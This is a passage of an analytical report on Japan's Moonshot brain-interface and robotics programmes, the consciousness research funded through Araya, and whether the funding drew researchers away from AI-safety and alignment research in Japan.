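A month earlier, experts on the Strategy Promotion Council had raised a more basic problem. They saw no strong connection between social avatars, BMIs and in-body avatars, and suggested reorganising the programme if there wasn't one. Hagita responded by funding more work across projects, which will receive about 35% of the money in the second half. His main example is "End of Kaigo" (*kaigo* means nursing care), in which a person who can't manage alone would use brain signals to direct a robot that helps them eat, wash or talk to a doctor, while sensors in their body monitor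 their health. This would connect the BMIs, the robots and the capsules, but Yamanishi's modified immune cells would remain separate.

A speaker also objected that avatars could widen the gap between rich and poor, because only some people would have access to them. Hagita answered the speaker's questions about impostors and in-body devices but did not address this objection.

Investors usually want a return within a few years, so a programme that tries to attract private money may end up with less bold and novel research. The Moonshot programme replaced ImPACT partly because critics had found some of ImPACT's research lacking in those qualities, as Moonshot's founding paper acknowledges. The specialists who reviewed Goal 3 similarly criticised some projects for concentrating on near-term products when they should have been doing more fundamental work towards 2050.

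However, public support for Goal 1 lasts ten years at most and will run out around 2030, two decades before the goal is due. Work after that will need other funding. Because clinical trials are expensive, this is a good reason to seek investors for a BMI that is nearly ready for patients, but a much weaker reason to judge early research by whether it attracts investors.

### Nine conditions

CSTI attached nine conditions to its decision and gave the programme until the end of March 2026 to respond. Hagita presented his answers on 5 March.

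| What CSTI required | Hagita's answer |
|---|---|
| A new mix of projects and a policy for dividing the money | All seven managers stay, with extra money for those leading a target |
| Benchmarks that allow comparison within Japan and abroad | Develop a set covering conversation, robots, BMIs and in-body devices |
| Specific technical levels for years eight and ten | Milestones for 2028 and 2030, with detailed values set separately |
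| A plan for bringing the technology into use | Start two services by 2030, one for work and one for independent living |
| A new management system for in-body avatars | A larger role for Kitano, two more advisers, and a doctor with experience of clinical trials |
| A policy on links with related programmes | Work with Goal 3, and consider a link with the K Program |
| A joint plan with Goal 3 for basic technology, standards and ethics | Shared research and data, and a joint demonstration in 2030 |
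| A plan for training people, including a change of generation | A training programme for future research leaders |
| A plan for international cooperation | Expand from Dubai to Singapore and Europe |

The benchmarks matter most for judging the programme in future, and they were at an early stage. In January 2026, 21 people from Goal 1, including six of the seven project managers, discussed them at a workshop with the BioRobotics Institute of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy. Hagita said the programme aimed to design the benchmarks. The institute is a competent partner, but one of its professors, Arianna Menciassi, was one of the outside specialists who had assessed Goal 1 four months earlier. If she assesses it again, she could be using tests that her own institute helped to write.

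The milestones for years eight and ten remain general. By 2028, avatars should be able to raise productivity in industries such as finance, retail and real estate. For 2030, Hagita has added manufacturing, with Murata Machinery and Mitsubishi Motors as possible partners. Workers in semiconductor and food factories can spend more than half an hour getting in and out of clean areas, and a remotely operated robot could stay inside. This is a better business case than most earlier demonstrations offered, because a company could measure the time saved.

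CSTI wanted each project to hand over, by the eighth-year review due around 2028, to people young enough to lead the research after the programme ends. Hagita's training programme will give researchers in their thirties and early forties experience of everything from basic research to starting a business. But the plan names no successors and sets no date for any of the seven managers to step down.

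### Goal 3 starts again

CSTI treated Goal 3 more severely. Its outside reviewers had found good work in individual projects but little integration between them, and doubted that the projects had followed the director's central idea of AI and robots developing together. In April 2025, JST had itself asked for a major overhaul because large language models and huge investments abroad in humanoid robots had changed the field.

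The original 2030 targets included a robot that at least 90% of people would feel comfortable working alongside, under certain rules. The Cabinet Office's assessment of Goal 3 replaced them with a prototype of a general-purpose humanoid that can complete a series of tasks in a particular workplace, with help from people. CSTI argued that the robot should have a human shape because people have designed the world's tools, doors and stairs for themselves. It also asked for research towards a humanoid that can handle any situation.

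A new director, Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo, took over and chose 14 projects from 53 applicants. Kuniyoshi (2026), in *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」*, describes three sizes of project:

- Three large ones, with 3 billion yen each over five years, will build complete humanoids. One is meant to change an adult's incontinence pads by 2030, another to help people move house, and the third to work on building sites.
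- Four medium-sized ones, with 1 billion yen each over five years, cover areas such as farm work and the control of force.
- Seven small ones, with 100 million yen each over three years, work on components such as artificial skin.

This adds up to 13.7 billion yen in direct costs. Goal 3's eleven earlier projects cost about 26.3 billion yen in their first five years, though that figure may include overheads. More than half of the new managers are under 50, so Goal 3 has already made much of the generational change that is still only planned for Goal 1.

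Kuniyoshi suggests that people could operate the new humanoids through Goal 1's avatar platform. Kuniyoshi's survey of foreign competitors also describes the usual method in China, where people operate robots remotely to produce data for training the robots to act alone. If Goal 3 does the same, Goal 1's operators may be useful mainly for producing training data.

All four goals that CSTI reviewed in November 2025 continued, as Goal 5 had in June 2024. Even a goal with a poor rating continued, so continuation is weak evidence of success. Changes in targets, directors and projects are better evidence of what CSTI thought. By that standard Goal 1 did well, since it kept its director and all seven managers.

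### A link with economic security

Hagita's plan also mentions a possible link between BMI-controlled avatars and the brain-technology part of the K Program, a separate government scheme that funds technologies important to Japan's economic security. The scheme is meant to keep Japan from depending on other countries for critical technologies, and to give it some that other countries need. The government wants the results for public uses as well as commercial ones.

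In March 2026 the link was only under consideration, and Hagita did not say which projects it would involve. It has a clear appeal for CSTI, which believes Japan has a technical lead in BMIs, wants to keep that lead, and wants others to share the cost. But research for economic security can come with limits on who may see the results, which could make it harder to publish data or work with foreign laboratories, including those of Chang and Grayden.

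## What did the money do for research on consciousness?

JST's evaluators gave Kanai's project an S grade in 2025 for many reasons, none of them about consciousness. But the project's grant also supported at least two papers in which researchers at Araya used theories of consciousness to design AI. Kanai was already combining the two in 2018, with money from a private foundation. The Moonshot programme gave him a much larger project on brain interfaces, and the consciousness research continued alongside it.

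### From visual perception to Araya

Kanai graduated from Kyoto University's science faculty in 2000 and completed a Utrecht University PhD in 2005 on how people process what they see. He then worked at the California Institute of Technology, University College London and the University of Sussex, where he was a reader in cognitive neuroscience. JST had backed Kanai before the Moonshot programme existed, through a scheme for individual researchers called PRESTO, which is listed in his profile from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that follows emerging science.

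Vision is a natural place to start studying consciousness, because people can look straight at something without being aware of it. In a well-known experiment, viewers concentrating on the players in a video often miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks among them. In 2010 Kanai and two colleagues proposed a way to distinguish failures of perception from failures of attention. Two years later he and Naotsugu Tsuchiya wrote an article on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red.

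Kanai founded Araya and has worked there full time since 2015. The company mainly applies AI and neuroscience in industry, but he continued to publish theory. In their information generation theory (2019), Kanai and colleagues propose that consciousness lets a brain produce its own versions of events that are not in front of it. Their information closure theory (2020) links consciousness to a level of activity that an observer can predict from that activity's past, without knowing the finer details.

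Araya also received private money for this kind of work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave it $222,750 for *Linking Machine Intelligence to Consciousness*, a three-year project that began in July 2018 with Kanai as director. Kanai disputed the common division between intelligence, often seen as performance on tasks, and consciousness, often seen as private and impossible for others to observe. The foundation says the research sought a link between consciousness and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Kanai had therefore connected consciousness with AI more than two years before work on the Moonshot project began.

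### Why study consciousness and brain interfaces together?

Kanai has argued that consciousness researchers should look beyond the human brain. In *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, Kanai and Fujisawa (2024) propose that a complete theory should let researchers determine whether any fully described physical system, such as a brain, a hurricane or a computer, is conscious. They reason that consciousness is a natural phenomenon and should obey the same laws everywhere, as gravity does. Researchers could test such a theory on people and some animals, then apply it to AI, much as astronomers infer what distant planets are like without visiting them.

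Some theorists object that only living tissue can be conscious. Kanai and Fujisawa answer that such a theory could still be universal if it defined exactly what counts as a neuron. They think only one of the three leading theories they examine meets their standard in its present form, and nobody can yet carry out its calculations for a real brain.

The theory they want would be relevant to brain interfaces, though their paper does not mention them. It would identify which neurons produce an experience and predict whether that experience is more like seeing or hearing. Much brain activity never reaches awareness, so a decoder meant to display what a person imagines could instead display something their eyes had registered but they had never noticed. Knowing which activity is conscious would help prevent this.

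The original plan to link brains raises the question of whether two people joined by a fast enough connection would still be two conscious people or would become one. A universal theory of consciousness should have an answer, and a working link between brains would be one of the few ways to test its answer.

Kanai has shown an interest in this side of brain interfaces. In October 2025 he hosted a talk at the Consciousness Club Tokyo by Max Hodak, who runs an American brain-implant company. The talk was called "Towards Consciousness Engineering", and Kanai recommended it to everyone interested in consciousness.

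These connections help theorists more than engineers, whose decoders work without a theory of experience. An implant that records both what a person sees and what they report seeing would be an excellent tool for studying awareness.

### Which papers acknowledge the grant?

Researchers normally list the grants that supported a paper at the end of it, and Kanai's Moonshot grant is number JPMJMS2012. A listed grant may have paid for several salaries or only some computing time, so an acknowledgement is good evidence that the money helped but doesn't show how much.

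Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) acknowledge only this grant in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*. They argue that an AI with the mechanisms described by three theories of consciousness could imagine itself in unfamiliar situations, and so learn new skills from little experience. A rat can mentally replay a route it has run, or try out a possible route before choosing one. On current evidence, only people can imagine themselves doing something entirely new, such as flying to the moon, and the four researchers want machines to do this too.

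They aimed to make AI more capable. They conclude that a generally intelligent machine would probably function much as a conscious being does. They add that it may never be possible to establish whether the machine would feel anything, and that this may make no practical difference. The work is consciousness research in that it draws on theories of the human mind, but it would interest an AI company as much as a philosopher.

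The second paper, *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2024), tested one of those theories. Global workspace theory holds that people become aware of information when it wins a place in a small shared workspace, which then broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. The researchers built a software agent on this plan, and the Moonshot grant was again the only funding they acknowledged. Four of the five worked at Araya, and the fifth had worked there earlier. The paper credits Kanai with obtaining the money.

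The agent had to find an object, such as a chair, in a simulated building. It could see its surroundings and hear a sound from the object, but the sound stopped partway through the search. Separate modules for vision and hearing fed a small shared memory, whose contents went back to both modules at the next step. The researchers compared this agent with one that had a more conventional memory.

The workspace agent found the object about 80% of the time at nearly every memory size tested. The conventional agent was less reliable, with success rates as low as just over 60%, and became competitive only with a larger memory. An agent that moved at random never succeeded.

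Dossa and colleagues also trained small networks to identify, from an agent's memory alone, what kind of object it was looking for. The networks' accuracy fell abruptly for both agents once the sound stopped, although a global workspace is supposed to retain information. The researchers suggested that the task was too easy to show the benefits of a workspace, and called for more demanding simulated environments.

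The experiment shows that a small shared memory can make a navigating agent more dependable. It isn't evidence that the agent experiences anything, even though the design meets a published list of indicators for a global workspace. The experiment also fits the official project better than the paper's title suggests, because software that finds its way around a building by sight and sound is a reasonable part of Arulkumaran's work on AI for robots.

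Three other papers have a less clear connection to the grant, or none. In *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace* (2022), Juliani, Kanai and Sasai, who all worked at Araya, found that a general-purpose neural network already met several requirements of global workspace theory, although other researchers had developed it for unrelated reasons. The Moonshot grant probably supported this paper, since Juliani's other paper that year acknowledges the grant, but that is an inference from who wrote it and when.

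The US National Library of Medicine's archived copy of the universal-theory paper has no funding statement. This proves little, because the archive's copy of the global workspace experiment also lacks the funding statement that the journal printed.

Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex wrote the last paper alone, but it is easy to mistake for Araya's work because Kanai shared it on social media. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) shows mathematically how symmetries in a system can produce simpler levels of description that work without reference to the details below. Rosas thanks Kanai for feedback and conversation, but his funding came from the British government's Safeguarded AI programme, the research organisation PIBBSS and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. His definition of emergence cites and draws on Araya's information closure theory, which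 Kanai's group published before the Moonshot project started.

| Paper | Araya's part | Acknowledged funding |
|---|---|---|
| *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* | Written by Araya researchers | Moonshot grant only |
| *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace* | All three authors | Not established; probably the Moonshot grant |
| *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* | Four of five authors | Moonshot grant only |
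| *Toward a universal theory of consciousness* | Both authors | None in the archive copy, which may be incomplete |
| *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* | None | Safeguarded AI, PIBBSS, Open Philanthropy |

Another of Kanai's ideas, proposed with Rufin VanRullen in 2021, was to connect separately trained AI networks, such as one for vision and one for language, through a shared workspace that translates information from each into a form the others can use. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) still includes their proposal in the history of the subject, along with two recent attempts to build such workspaces, one of them inside a large language model. The proposal came out in the Moonshot project's first year, when the Templeton grant was still running or had only just ended, so much of the thinking behind it probably predates the Moonshot money.

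### What the project had to deliver

The project's official tasks did not include any of this theoretical work. Its milestones, like CSTI's new target for 2030, are about decoding and communication, so even an excellent theory of consciousness would not by itself meet any of them.

The project's biological and engineering papers match these milestones much more closely. The pig experiments, the speech recordings and the picture study with epilepsy patients all deal with obtaining or interpreting a signal. Even the picture study, which comes closest to examining what patients experience, did not explain how brain activity becomes experience.

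Kanai nevertheless recruited people who knew consciousness research well. Masafumi Oizumi of the University of Tokyo, one of the project's principal investigators, was first author on a 2014 paper that set out a major version of integrated information theory. The theory explains consciousness by how far a system's parts act as a whole. In the Moonshot project, Oizumi works on decoding software. Shuntaro Sasai contributed to both papers that acknowledge the grant, and his group ran the 175-hour speech study.

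These appointments are the best evidence that the programme redirected the field. A theorist who spends a year on electrodes and speech recordings has less time for theory. But brain decoding gives theorists data they would otherwise lack, and large recording projects are hard to pay for with small academic grants.

Kanai kept working on theory as well as engineering, including two subjects that don't help much with typing through an implant. In October 2025 he announced the publication of a paper on meta-representations, a brain's representations of its own mental states. He and Fujisawa had said in 2024 that researchers still lacked a rigorous definition of these. Also in October 2025, he posted an essay with Yuwei Sun and Manuel Baltieri on whether an artificial consciousness would need to be always on, rather than starting afresh with each request.

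### Who else paid?

Japanese consciousness researchers had several other sources of public money. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) distributes Grants-in-Aid, for which academics generally propose their own topics. Among the programmes JSPS supports is Qualia Structure, which studies the felt qualities of experience. JST also funds research teams through its CREST scheme. Both Grants-in-Aid and CREST can fund work on perception and awareness that doesn't aim to produce an avatar.

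A sponsor list from a brain-science event of the Japanese Neural Network Society includes 11 Grant-in-Aid programmes and six CREST projects among its main sponsors. One Grant-in-Aid programme studies how the mind generates time, and the CREST projects include work on hallucinations and on "cognitive feelings", which connect perception with emotion. Most of the others are about brain cells, movement or behaviour, and the list gives no amounts, so it is better evidence of a varied brain-science community than of a large budget for consciousness research.

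The same list has two projects from Goal 1, Kanai's and Ishiguro's, but seven from Goal 9, the Moonshot goal on peace of mind. These include a project that combines Buddhism with engineering and brain science, one on "awareness music", and one on how serotonin affects optimism. Goal 9 is therefore a better place than the Internet of Brains to start looking for Moonshot money spent on inner experience.

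Araya's staff also had other funding. One of its researchers took part in a Grant-in-Aid project on the structure of consciousness from 2018 to 2021 and in another on introspection from 2021. The same person worked on a Goal 9 project and a Toyota Foundation project on how people and artificial agents should live together.

These sources differ greatly in size. At about 110 yen to the dollar, the Templeton grant was worth roughly 24 million yen, or 8 million a year. JST's ceiling for the Goal 1 projects it chose in 2022 works out at 500 to 750 million yen a year. If Kanai's budget was similar, 2% of it would have been more than the Templeton grant provided each year. A small part of a brain-interface project's budget could therefore have made a real difference to Araya's theorists.

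### Twenty new postdocs

On 16 November 2025, Kanai (2025) announced that Araya was recruiting about 20 postdoctoral researchers. The topics he listed were scaling laws for brain decoding, computational models of consciousness, and mathematical theories of consciousness. The advertisement was for people "passionate about NeuroAI and the Science of Consciousness".

The first topic continues the project's speech research. Two weeks earlier, Kanai had reported that, with more data, EEG decoding had reached 96% accuracy on 512 phrases for the best participant. The other two topics match none of the project's milestones. If Araya divided the 20 posts evenly among the three topics, about 13 would go to consciousness research, a large group for this field.

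Kanai did not name a funder in the announcement. If a postdoc costs 8 million yen a year, 20 would cost 160 million, between a fifth and a third of a Goal 1 project's annual ceiling. JST is unlikely to have allowed that much for posts that mostly have no connection with a milestone, especially since CSTI did not decide to continue Goal 1 until twelve days after the announcement. Araya could be paying for the posts from its commercial income, another grant, or a mix of sources in which Moonshot money covers only the decoding posts.

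After five years of Moonshot funding, Araya was advertising for more theorists. Whoever is paying, the recruitment suggests that brain interfaces have not pushed consciousness research aside at the company.

### How far was the research "channelled"?

At Araya, the programme is best described as having subsidised consciousness research alongside its main work. The grant paid for some theory that no milestone required, and Kanai's interest in linking consciousness with AI predated the funding. JST gained a project manager who already had a company, an international reputation and a reason to want better brain recordings, and it did not have to persuade him to change direction.

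Goal 1 was largely separate from the rest of Japanese consciousness science, whose researchers could apply for Grants-in-Aid or CREST money. Many of the people Kanai's project recruited were specialists in implants, movement or robotics who had no consciousness research to abandon. The project could plausibly have drawn a few people away from consciousness research, above all Oizumi and Sasai, whose theoretical skills it used for decoding. Showing that it did would require knowing how they would have spent those years without the grant.

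The claim that the money steered the field towards "joining humans with AI" also conflates two kinds of work. The brain interfaces join people to AI in a modest sense, because software interprets their signals and carries out their wishes. The two consciousness papers that acknowledge the grant involve no human user and are about giving machines some of the abilities that consciousness seems to give people. The Templeton grant in 2018 had the same subject.

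## Did the funding draw researchers away from catastrophic-risk research?

Probably very few, if any. Goal 1 paid several people who could have worked on the dangers of advanced AI, but there is no documented case of anyone giving up such work to join it. Kanai co-hosted a conference on AI alignment in the third year of his Moonshot project and later co-founded a Japanese alignment network. For the programme to have drawn researchers away, four things would have to be true:

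1. The money reached people who were able to do risk research.
2. It changed what they worked on.
3. Without it, they would have worked on risk.
4. Japan had less risk research as a result.

There is good evidence that Moonshot funding reached researchers who could have worked on catastrophic risk, and some evidence that it changed their work. There is almost no evidence that they would have studied catastrophic risk without the funding, partly because Japan had so few places to do so.

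### What risk research did Japan have?

When research on Goal 1 began in December 2020, Japan had no organisation that could have hired many risk researchers. The best overview of the field is Esa Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, which draws on about 120 hours of research into budgets and grant applications. Its figures are estimates by an interested party, since Koskinen is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, one of the groups that need money. Koskinen dates the first AI-safety gatherings in Japan to 2018 but says they became regular only after AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. Its founder personally paid for the group's first year.

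The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is a non-profit that tries to build a community of alignment researchers. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, works at Keio University and the national research institute RIKEN. Takahashi (2024) wrote in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* that in June 2024 ALIGN had about 100 active online members and was preparing the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. One of its research projects looked for the moment in training when a language model learns a pattern in its data. Another studied whether a society of people, AI and superintelligent AI could be stable.

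Takahashi's slides give September 2024 as ALIGN's founding date, three months after the talk, so this was probably its formal launch. According to Koskinen, ALIGN had six board members and almost no budget by 2026.

The government's own organisation is much larger. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside IPA, a public agency for information technology. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, and the director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo, according to J-AISI (2026). In April 2026 the institute had 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere, while its British counterpart had more than 200, according to the Cabinet Office's plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). The institute's supplementary funding rose from 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 budget to 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 budget.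 The prime minister wants the institute to grow to 200 people, though the roadmap provides for only 100 by fiscal 2028.

| Organisation | Main work | People in 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI | Guides, standards, evaluation, international cooperation | 31 staff | 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget |
| Shiba AI Lab | Technical safety research | About 35 researchers | Almost none |
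| Independent researchers | Technical and governance research | About 25 | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | Seminars, governance work, conferences | 6 board members | Almost none |
| ALIGN | Talks and support for researchers | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AGI Hub | Public education about extreme risks | 4 board members | $1,250 a month, for one employee |
| TARA Tokyo | Technical training | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a full-time salary |

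Koskinen estimates that the whole field outside J-AISI had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time paid jobs. Some people may also appear in the table more than once. In *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, for example, Ajay describes teaching a safety course, doing research with Shiba AI Lab and working for a company with a J-AISI contract.

J-AISI has done little work on catastrophic risk. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety in terms of harm to people, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, without mentioning loss of human control. The Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI lacked the people and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and had therefore produced only guides for companies. J-AISI did publish an evaluation tool in September 2025, but the Cabinet Office says NEC and other contractors developed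 it.

The new money should bring J-AISI closer to risk research. The government wants it to examine advanced models before release and test whether they would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Ajay's employer is building a test environment for such models under contract. This work addresses misuse, which is part of catastrophic risk, but not how to keep a very capable AI under control.

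Japan also lost an annual conference. AI Safety Tokyo ran the Technical AI Safety conference in 2024 and 2025. The second drew 169 people to Tokyo Midtown Tower on 12 April 2025, according to *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*. The next was held in Oxford on 14 May 2026. Its partners were an Oxford University research group and the company Noeon Research, and its sponsor was MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, according to *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*. Koskinen takes the move as a sign that Tokyo lacked the funding to keep a conference that had started there.

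### How do the sums compare?

The table's Goal 1 figure is based on JST's ceiling for the four projects it chose in 2022, on the assumption that the three older ones cost about the same. The table converts Koskinen's dollar figure at 157 yen to the dollar, the rate implied by Koskinen's conversions.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One Goal 1 project, at the ceiling | 500–750 million yen a year |
| All seven projects, at the ceiling | 3.5–5.25 billion yen a year |
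| J-AISI, fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | 380 million yen |
| J-AISI, fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | 8.8 billion yen |
| Extra money that groups and researchers outside J-AISI could use well in 2027, by Koskinen's estimate | About 330 million yen |
| Support for a SoftBank-led consortium to build a Japanese AI model, fiscal 2026 | 387.3 billion yen |

Until the end of 2025, a single Goal 1 project could cost more in a year than J-AISI received in a supplementary budget. But the institute's latest supplementary funding is probably more than all of Goal 1 costs in a year, although J-AISI may take longer than a year to spend it. Groups outside J-AISI have not benefited, because the institute has no grant programme. Koskinen says other public money for safety research goes through schemes designed for companies and consortia.

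The public funding for the SoftBank consortium is far larger than either. The consortium could receive up to a trillion yen over five years, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026). Its first-year funding exceeds everything JST had received for its seven Moonshot goals by May 2025. If public money is competing with safety groups for AI engineers, the consortium's funding is a more likely source of that competition than Goal 1.

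### What Kanai and Araya did about alignment

In March 2023 Araya and Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety, held a two-day alignment conference in Tokyo. They wanted to explain to Japanese researchers the problem of controlling AI, according to their announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*. Kanai discussed alignment on stage with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on extreme risks. The conference's *Event details* lists talks the next day by Kanai on consciousness and intelligence and by Richard Ngo on the arguments for misalignment.

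The conference had 65 participants, 27 of them from Japan. The organisers' *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that Araya had since hired at least one researcher to work full time on alignment. It does not say who paid the salary or how long the job was to last. Araya already had three of the Moonshot project's research tasks at the time, so even one such job counts against the idea that the funding had turned the company away from alignment.

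In December 2023 Kanai took part in the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). SCAI's profile of him, *Ryota Kanai* (2023), introduces him as a Moonshot project manager who works on AI-assisted brain interfaces. It doesn't record whether he discussed risk, but it suggests that the Moonshot job raised his standing among people who discuss AI policy.

By June 2024 Kanai was also a co-founder of ALIGN, and Ippei Fujisawa of Araya was one of its directors. Takahashi listed their paper on a universal theory of consciousness among ALIGN's projects. Whether the paper counts as risk research depends on the definition. Takahashi defines alignment broadly enough to include how people and future AI could live together in society, and people in such a society would need to know which machines are conscious. But a test for consciousness would not show how to stop a dangerous machine, because an AI could cause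 a disaster whether or not it was conscious.

Kanai therefore did more to organise risk research than to conduct it. He helped bring the subject to Japan and gave it some of his company's time, but most of his own research remained on brain interfaces and consciousness.

### Did the money reach people who could do risk research?

The funding did draw some researchers away from catastrophic-risk research, but they were a minority of those it supported. Of the 19 principal investigators in Kanai's project in early 2023, perhaps five had a background in neural networks or theories of the mind that would transfer easily to alignment: Kanai, Sasai, Arulkumaran, Oizumi and Hayashi. Most of the others specialised in implants, sensors or human movement. Ishiguro's project also employs people who work on language models and dialogue, and some of them could probably study how such models go wrong.

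The programme did not recruit Takahashi, the Japanese researcher with the clearest earlier interest in catastrophic risk, as a principal investigator on the project. He had helped the government with draft guidelines on AI research in 2017 and published a paper on scenarios for future machine intelligence in 2018.

### Did it change what they worked on?

The funding probably drew some researchers away from catastrophic-risk research. Sasai and Oizumi, for example, spent time on decoding that they could have spent on theories of consciousness.

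However, neither subject is about AI risk. The grant could not have drawn someone away from AI risk research if they had never done any, though it may have made them less likely to start.

### Would they have worked on risk instead?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. The number of researchers that the field lost is

L = n × a × c × r

Here n is the number of people the project paid, a is the share of them who were able to do risk research, c is the share of that group whose work the money changed, and r is the share of those redirected who would otherwise have studied risk. If n is 19, a is 5/19 and c is 1/2, the project redirected 2.5 people who were able to do risk research. If r is 10%, the field lost a quarter of one researcher. It would have lost one researcher if r were 40%.

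My figures for a and c are rough judgements, and each investigator also employs staff, which would raise n. But r was probably low, especially in the early years, because before 2023 a Japanese researcher who wanted to work on alignment had no local institute to join and little chance of a salary. The more likely alternatives were consciousness research on a Grant-in-Aid, a university post in neuroscience or commercial work at Araya.

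The question matters even with a low r, because the field was so small. With only 2.5 paid jobs outside J-AISI in 2026, one more full-time researcher would have been noticeable. For the same reason, Araya's alignment hire in 2023 could have offset the whole loss.

### Was the field smaller as a result?

Japanese risk research grew while Goal 1 was running. AI Safety Tokyo and J-AISI both started between 2023 and early 2024, and ALIGN was active by mid-2024. This growth does not prove that Goal 1 was harmless, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 increased interest in AI safety everywhere, and the field might have grown faster without Goal 1. But it is hard to find a gap in the research that Goal 1 could have caused.

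Koskinen knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent safety research for around six months, and left the field because they found no funding. Koskinen guesses that the true number is two to four times as high, and does not mention the Moonshot programme as a cause of their leaving.

Cancelling Goal 1 would probably not have released money for risk research either. JST could spend its Moonshot fund only on the programme's goals, and none of them is about the safety of advanced AI. The money would more likely have gone to quantum computers or weather control.

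A better criticism is that the government could have set such a goal and didn't. In July 2025 the British and Canadian safety institutes announced an international fund for alignment research, which the Cabinet Office puts at around 3 billion yen. That is the most JST allows for a single Goal 1 project over four years. Japan could evidently have afforded a similar fund whether or not it funded Goal 1.

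Goal 1 therefore took up the time of a few people who could have contributed to risk research, but its net effect on the field was probably close to zero. Nobody has measured this effect. One could compare the later careers of people who won Moonshot money with those of people who narrowly missed it. The 2022 call had seven unsuccessful applicants, but most of its places were for in-body devices and law, so the call for Kanai's project would be more informative. Asking the project's AI researchers what they would have done without the grant would be quicker but less reliable.

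### Why else might the field be small?

**The calls were for work on avatars and human abilities.** In slides published by JST (2021), Hagita presented Goal 1 as an answer to Japan's ageing population and shortage of workers, and CSTI still described it that way in 2025. Applicants had to show how they would help to meet the goal's targets, so a proposal on loss of control would not have fitted. The law and security projects worked on safety problems other than loss of control.

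National AI policy has a similar emphasis. The Cabinet Office's AI plan (2026) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Koskinen believes that the bodies above J-AISI mainly want to attract investment in AI, which limits what the institute can do. The government may well have kept risk research small by funding other subjects, without drawing anyone away from risk research.

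Robotics already had people and money in Japan before Goal 1 existed, and remote-controlled robots were a national strength. In December 2025 the prime minister's instructions on AI included a Japanese general-purpose model for AI robots. Robotics also influences what safety researchers study. J-AISI has a working group on it, and the Cabinet Office plans to commission research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. A Japanese engineer who wants to work on safety may therefore find it easier to get paid for preventing robots from injuring workers than for studying whether an AI could deceive its developers.

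**Private funding was small and came from abroad.** The Long Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on extreme risks, helped pay for the 2023 conference. Many people in Japan know only of that fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and some don't know that they can apply abroad. Koskinen estimates that a successful application to a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours. Koskinen's circle made 20 to 25 applications in 2026, and the only successful ones were for small sums to rent venues. Some people also can't accept foreign grants because of visa, tax or banking rules, and no Japanese organisation exists to receive the money for them.

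**Language made the field harder to enter.** Some participants in the 2023 conference had trouble following the ideas. The organisers attributed this partly to language and partly to different basic assumptions about AI, and they planned to use less technical language next time. Koskinen reports that officials who want to learn about extreme risks still have too little to read in Japanese, and that the community is split between people with very different levels of English and Japanese.

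**The career was insecure and badly paid.** Most grants lasted six to twelve months. A mid-career researcher in Japan earns about $40,000 a year, while Koskinen found entry-level AI safety research jobs, mostly abroad, that paid $80,000 to $110,000. Researchers who could get one of those jobs have a strong reason to leave.

Koskinen and Ajay disagree about which of these problems to solve first. Koskinen thinks $2.1 million would let existing groups hire more than 40 people in 2027. Ajay argues that money will achieve little until Japan chooses a speciality, because skilled researchers won't move to a country without a clear problem to work on. Ajay gives the example of Singapore, which published research priorities, concentrated on testing AI, and in July 2026 attracted the first foreign office of the safety organisation FAR.AI.

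Ajay admits that the Singapore strategy may not have caused FAR.AI's move. Koskinen has better evidence for Japan, since the people who left had problems to work on but no salary. But Ajay is probably right about J-AISI, which already has money and is still deciding how to spend it. Either account explains why the field is small, even if Goal 1 drew no one away.

### Is joining brains to AI a form of safety?

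If it is, Kanai's project was itself a kind of risk research, and the claim that it drew people away would largely collapse. Elon Musk has defended the implant company Neuralink on these grounds. The argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will think and act too fast for people to supervise.
2. Part of the problem is that people can communicate with computers only by typing, speaking and reading, which are slow.
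3. A direct link to the brain would remove this bottleneck.
4. People could then keep pace with AI and stay in control, because the AI would work as part of their own thinking.

Goal 1's founders did not rely on this argument. In JST's *Expanding human potential* (2019), the working group mentions the historian Yuval Noah Harari's vision of a superior kind of human, but worries that only a few people would benefit. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) set up its "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter" on 1 January 2026. The chapter's manifesto addresses a different question, namely how people and AI can live side by side and avert catastrophic risks, which does not require connecting anyone's brain to a computer.

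The argument fails today because brain interfaces carry less information than speech. A healthy person using one to supervise an AI would be slower than someone using a keyboard. Implants will improve, so this objection may not last.

The difference in thinking speed is harder to overcome. Suppose a supervisor spends a share t of the working day thinking and the rest reading and typing, and a brain link makes the reading and typing k times as fast. The supervisor's overall speed rises by a factor of

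S = 1 / [t + (1 − t)/k]

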